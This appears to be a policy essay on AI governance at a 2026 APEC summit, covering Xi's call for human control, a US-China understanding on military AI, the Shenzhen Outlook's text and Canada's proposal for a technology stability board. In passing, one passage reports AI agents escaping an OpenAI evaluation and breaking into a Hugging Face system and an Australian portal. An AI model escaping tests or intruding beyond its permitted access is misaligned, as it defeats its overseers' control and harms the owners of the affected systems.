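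Xi addressed his safety message to the United States. EconoTimes reports that he urged China and the United States to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) likewise presents human control as Xi's answer to Trump's warning about innovation. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", which may be why EconoTimes uses both English words for the same appeal. American officials would want to know which he meant, because safety work might concern a model that deceives its testers, while security could include protecting the Communist Party from criticism.

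"Human control" also needs a more specific definition. OpenAI's staff could have switched off the agents that escaped in May, so in one sense the agents were under human control, but the staff let the evaluation continue. A principle that would have prevented the July attack on Hugging Face would have to specify who watches an agent during a test, what counts as a warning and when that person must stop it. Xi and Trump could probably agree on the general principle in an afternoon, but engineers from both countries would need months to agree on these details, and much of what they discussed would be commercially sensitive.

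An agreement between only the United States and China would have advantages. The two countries have most of the largest AI supercomputers, and two negotiators can settle a text faster than the UN's 193 members can. Trump might also accept it more easily, since a bargain with one rival involves no world body. For Carney it would be a mixed success. Canadians would be safer if American and Chinese developers made fewer dangerous mistakes, but neither Canada nor Australia, whose portal the agents broke into, would have a say in the terms.

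### The understanding on military decisions

Scott Bessent, the American Treasury secretary, said the United States had an understanding with China that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. If it holds, it goes well beyond what Xi and Biden affirmed in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

Bessent reported an understanding, which is much weaker than a treaty. The American and Chinese governments both included the 2024 commitment in their published summaries of the meeting, and a matching Chinese statement would give Bessent's wider version similar standing. Xi's call for human control over AI is consistent with that version, but it concerned AI in general and does not confirm a promise about weapons. The Canadian and Chinese readouts of 17 November had just shown how differently two governments can describe the same conversation.

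The word "involved" is vague. If a system proposes 100 targets an hour and an officer must approve each one, the officer has 36 seconds per target and no time to check the intelligence behind it. The officer will probably approve nearly all of them, and so be involved in every decision while making hardly any. A stricter rule would require that officers have enough time and information to reject a target, and someone would have to record how often they did.

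The word "always" is also hard to interpret. Many warships carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would react too slowly. The crew decides when to switch the gun to that mode, and either navy could call that decision human involvement. If it counts, the understanding may require no change to existing weapons, but if it doesn't, both navies would have to give up this defence.

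Both countries' earlier policies give some reason for caution. The American military's directive on autonomous weapons calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not require a person to approve each attack. China said in 2018 that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons. In February 2026, 35 countries signed a declaration on military AI in Spain, but the United States and China did not. Given this record, even a loose shared promise would be progress. It could give officers on both sides a reason to object if a commander wanted to remove people from a decision.

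Neither country could easily check the other's compliance, since the same drone can fly with or without a person approving its attacks, and a software change can't be seen from outside. The two governments could still explain their rules to each other and agree on whom to call if an autonomous system did something its commanders had not ordered. Such a call would be a form of incident reporting between armed forces, probably in secret.

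### The Shenzhen Outlook

The leaders' text appears under two names. Xinhua's *2026 APEC Leaders' Shenzhen Outlook* (2026) announced that the meeting had adopted the Outlook on 19 November, while APEC's website has a page for a "2026 APEC Leaders' Declaration" in its yearly series. Leaders' meetings normally produce one general text, so both titles almost certainly refer to the same document. The previous year's leaders had issued a declaration, and "Outlook" sounds like a weaker commitment because it suggests a view of the future.

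In APEC's Shenzhen Outlook (2026), the leaders reaffirmed that APEC works on "voluntary, non-binding and consensus-building principles" and said they wanted it to be a better incubator of ideas. In the three paragraphs on innovation, they supported cooperation in science and technology, wider internet access, digital skills, and the use of new technology in health care, public services and small businesses. They also favoured "human-centric innovation" and "responsible approaches", without describing either.

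AI appears by name only once in those paragraphs, in the title of the APEC AI Initiative that leaders had endorsed in Gyeongju. Elsewhere the English text uses "digital and emerging technologies". In the one sentence about danger, the leaders encouraged members to address "potential risks such as data breaches, online scams and deliberate misuse" of those technologies.

In the Chinese version, APEC's *2026年亚太经合组织领导人深圳展望* (2026), the same sentence instead refers to the deliberate misuse of "artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies". This is closer to what APEC's digital ministers agreed in Chengdu in July, when they listed the misuse of AI as a risk. APEC works in English, so most delegations will have negotiated over the vaguer English version. A Chinese reader could still conclude that 21 leaders had recognised AI misuse as a danger, which an American reader of the English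 text could deny.

Someone may have removed the term "AI" from the English version for either or both of two reasons, though these are guesses. American negotiators may have wanted to avoid a leaders' statement that could serve as a basis for AI governance. Or they may have been unable to accept the ordinary name for the technology after Trump's September order, while other delegations refused to call a translation program "super intelligence". The phrase "digital and emerging technologies" would avoid that disagreement. The AI Initiative's title is older than the order, which would explain why it kept the term.

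#### Measured against Carney's two suggestions

The leaders' paragraphs on technology contain no plan to monitor AI. They also contain no reference to accidents, biological risks or loss of control.

The leaders went less far on sharing information than their ministers had in July. The ministers had called on members to exchange information and good practice about the risks they listed. The leaders encouraged members to address almost the same risks but left out the exchange. In the innovation section, they invited members to exchange good practices only on helping local companies and researchers grow. A Canadian official proposing a workshop on AI incidents could still cite the ministers' sentence, since the leaders did not cancel it, but it would have carried more weight if the leaders had repeated it.

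APEC's Chengdu forum statement, issued the day after the ministers met, is stronger still. It encourages AI development that puts *anquan* (safety or security) first, and asks members to consider policies that address risk and promote responsible use. It also supports open-source models with strong safeguards. The leaders' innovation section does not mention open source, but it does mention respect for intellectual property in developing new technology. American officials could cite that phrase against Chinese companies accused of copying American models, and authors could cite it against companies that trained models on their books.

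The consensus on AI that Chen Xu had announced two days earlier was thin, judging by the English text. It covered responsible approaches to technology in general and the undisputed point that scams and data breaches are harmful. Chen's announcement could still be true, since officials may have agreed to more in discussion than their leaders were willing to publish. But the text gave Canada no sentence it could quote to other governments in support of Carney's proposals.

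#### Measured against Gyeongju

In 2025 the leaders endorsed a new five-year programme with AI in its name. In 2026 they commended APEC's efforts, including that programme, but did not add another on AI alone. The 2025 declaration also left out multilateralism and the World Trade Organization, as GDN Online reported from Gyeongju, and the trade section of the Shenzhen Outlook leaves them out again. China says it supports both, but its taking over as host from South Korea did not change this, because the host can choose the theme and setting but cannot publish text that Washington rejects.

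A defender of the Outlook could say that continuing the AI programme through a year of disputes over chips and copying was an achievement. Officials can also raise incidents in the AI policy talks they agreed on in Chengdu, without further direction from their leaders. Vietnam, which hosts APEC in 2027, has joined the World AI Cooperation Organization and trades heavily with the United States, so it has good reasons to choose practical subjects that offend neither China nor the United States.

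### The statement on technology and jobs

The leaders also adopted a separate statement, which Xinhua announced in *APEC Statement on Harnessing Digital and Emerging Technologies for Employment and Prosperity* (2026). As the title suggests, it is about how members can use technology to create jobs and prosperity. The Outlook presents it as a continuation of the work that includes the AI Initiative, so the technologies the leaders had in mind clearly include AI.

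Of the topics the summit addressed, employment came closest to the economic risks on Carney's list. The Chinese text of the Outlook adds that governments should prepare workers for the jobs of the future, promote lifelong learning and retraining, protect workers' rights and improve social security where appropriate. No government opposes training workers, though they disagree about the details of these measures.

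APEC is a reasonable place for such work because members can compare programmes without giving up any control. If a retraining scheme in Singapore helped clerks find new jobs, officials in Manila could copy it. They should first check whether the clerks did better than similar people without training, since many would find jobs anyway in a growing economy. Retraining programmes have a mixed record, and good trials of them would be more useful to APEC members than another statement.

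Some of the same passages could increase the risks they don't mention. The leaders promised to keep investing in infrastructure for digital and emerging technologies, and in the Chinese text they supported reliable and affordable energy for it. In practice this means data centres and the power stations that supply them. This is sensible for countries that want the benefits of AI, but the innovation section does not link faster building to better testing.

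The Outlook's discussion of finance has a similar gap. In the Chinese text, the leaders stressed sound fiscal, monetary and financial policy as protection against shocks but did not connect those shocks to AI. Even a request for finance officials to study AI's risks to banks, like the one the G7 made in Évian, would have given Carney something to build on.

### Reactions and follow-up

Carney's call seems to have drawn little public reaction. On the day the Outlook appeared, Trump, Xi and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, held their first meeting as a group, with nuclear arms, Ukraine and the Middle East expected to dominate. Castillo and Kurtenbach's headline described the meeting as "eclipsing talk of open trade, AI". Putin, at his first APEC summit in nine years, asked the members for unity. Canada's proposal to share information about software failures was unlikely to get as much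 newspaper coverage as the three leaders' meeting.

Trump's speech was the most important response to Carney's call, whether or not he meant it as one. He did not address the exchange of information, so another government could still ask the US government a narrower question, such as whether American officials would warn other countries when AI agents escape from a test and accept such warnings in return.

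In Canada, debate about Carney's trip had focused mostly on canola, cars and foreign interference. AI governance probably gave his opponents less to attack than any of these, because nobody in Canada stood to lose money from it yet. That would change if Ottawa turned the idea into a reporting requirement for companies.

Karadeglija reported that Solomon was still calling for the technology stability board in early December, which suggests that Trump's speech had not persuaded him and Carney to drop the idea. China already had its own organisation to staff and find members for, so it has less need of a Canadian one unless the board brings in countries that will not join China's.

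### Britain's G20 presidency in 2027

Britain takes over the G20 presidency from the United States for 2027 and plans to make AI central to it, aiming for shared principles and standards, according to EconoTimes. This gives Canada an obvious place to take its proposal. Nine APEC members belong to the G20, including Japan and South Korea.

It also has a precedent that Carney knows well. G20 leaders set up the Financial Stability Board at a summit in London in April 2009, when Britain last held the chair. If Carney wants a technology stability board on the same pattern, the G20 could create it the same way, with a paragraph in a leaders' statement followed by a small secretariat, and no parliament would have to ratify a treaty first.

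In Osaka in June 2019, G20 leaders, including Trump and Xi, welcomed non-binding AI principles based on the OECD's. Trump's first administration evidently did not regard shared principles as an attack on American independence. But the leaders accepted only principles, and the rivalry with China over AI was much milder then.

The G20 also needs consensus, so the United States could block a British text just as it could block a Chinese one. But when the American government boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, the other members adopted a declaration without it. Such a declaration has some value on climate or debt, but one on frontier AI would leave out the government with authority over most of the leading developers. A board without the United States would depend on what American companies chose to tell it.

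Britain's support is also less certain than its plan suggests. It has one of the best government teams for testing models, but in February 2025 it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris summit's statement on AI. British ministers want American investment and access to American models, so they will be reluctant to spend a year quarrelling with Washington. They might instead choose technical work that Trump has not ruled out, such as common tests for models and a standard form for reporting incidents. Both would be close to what Carney suggested in Shenzhen, and British officials could draft them without using the word "governance".
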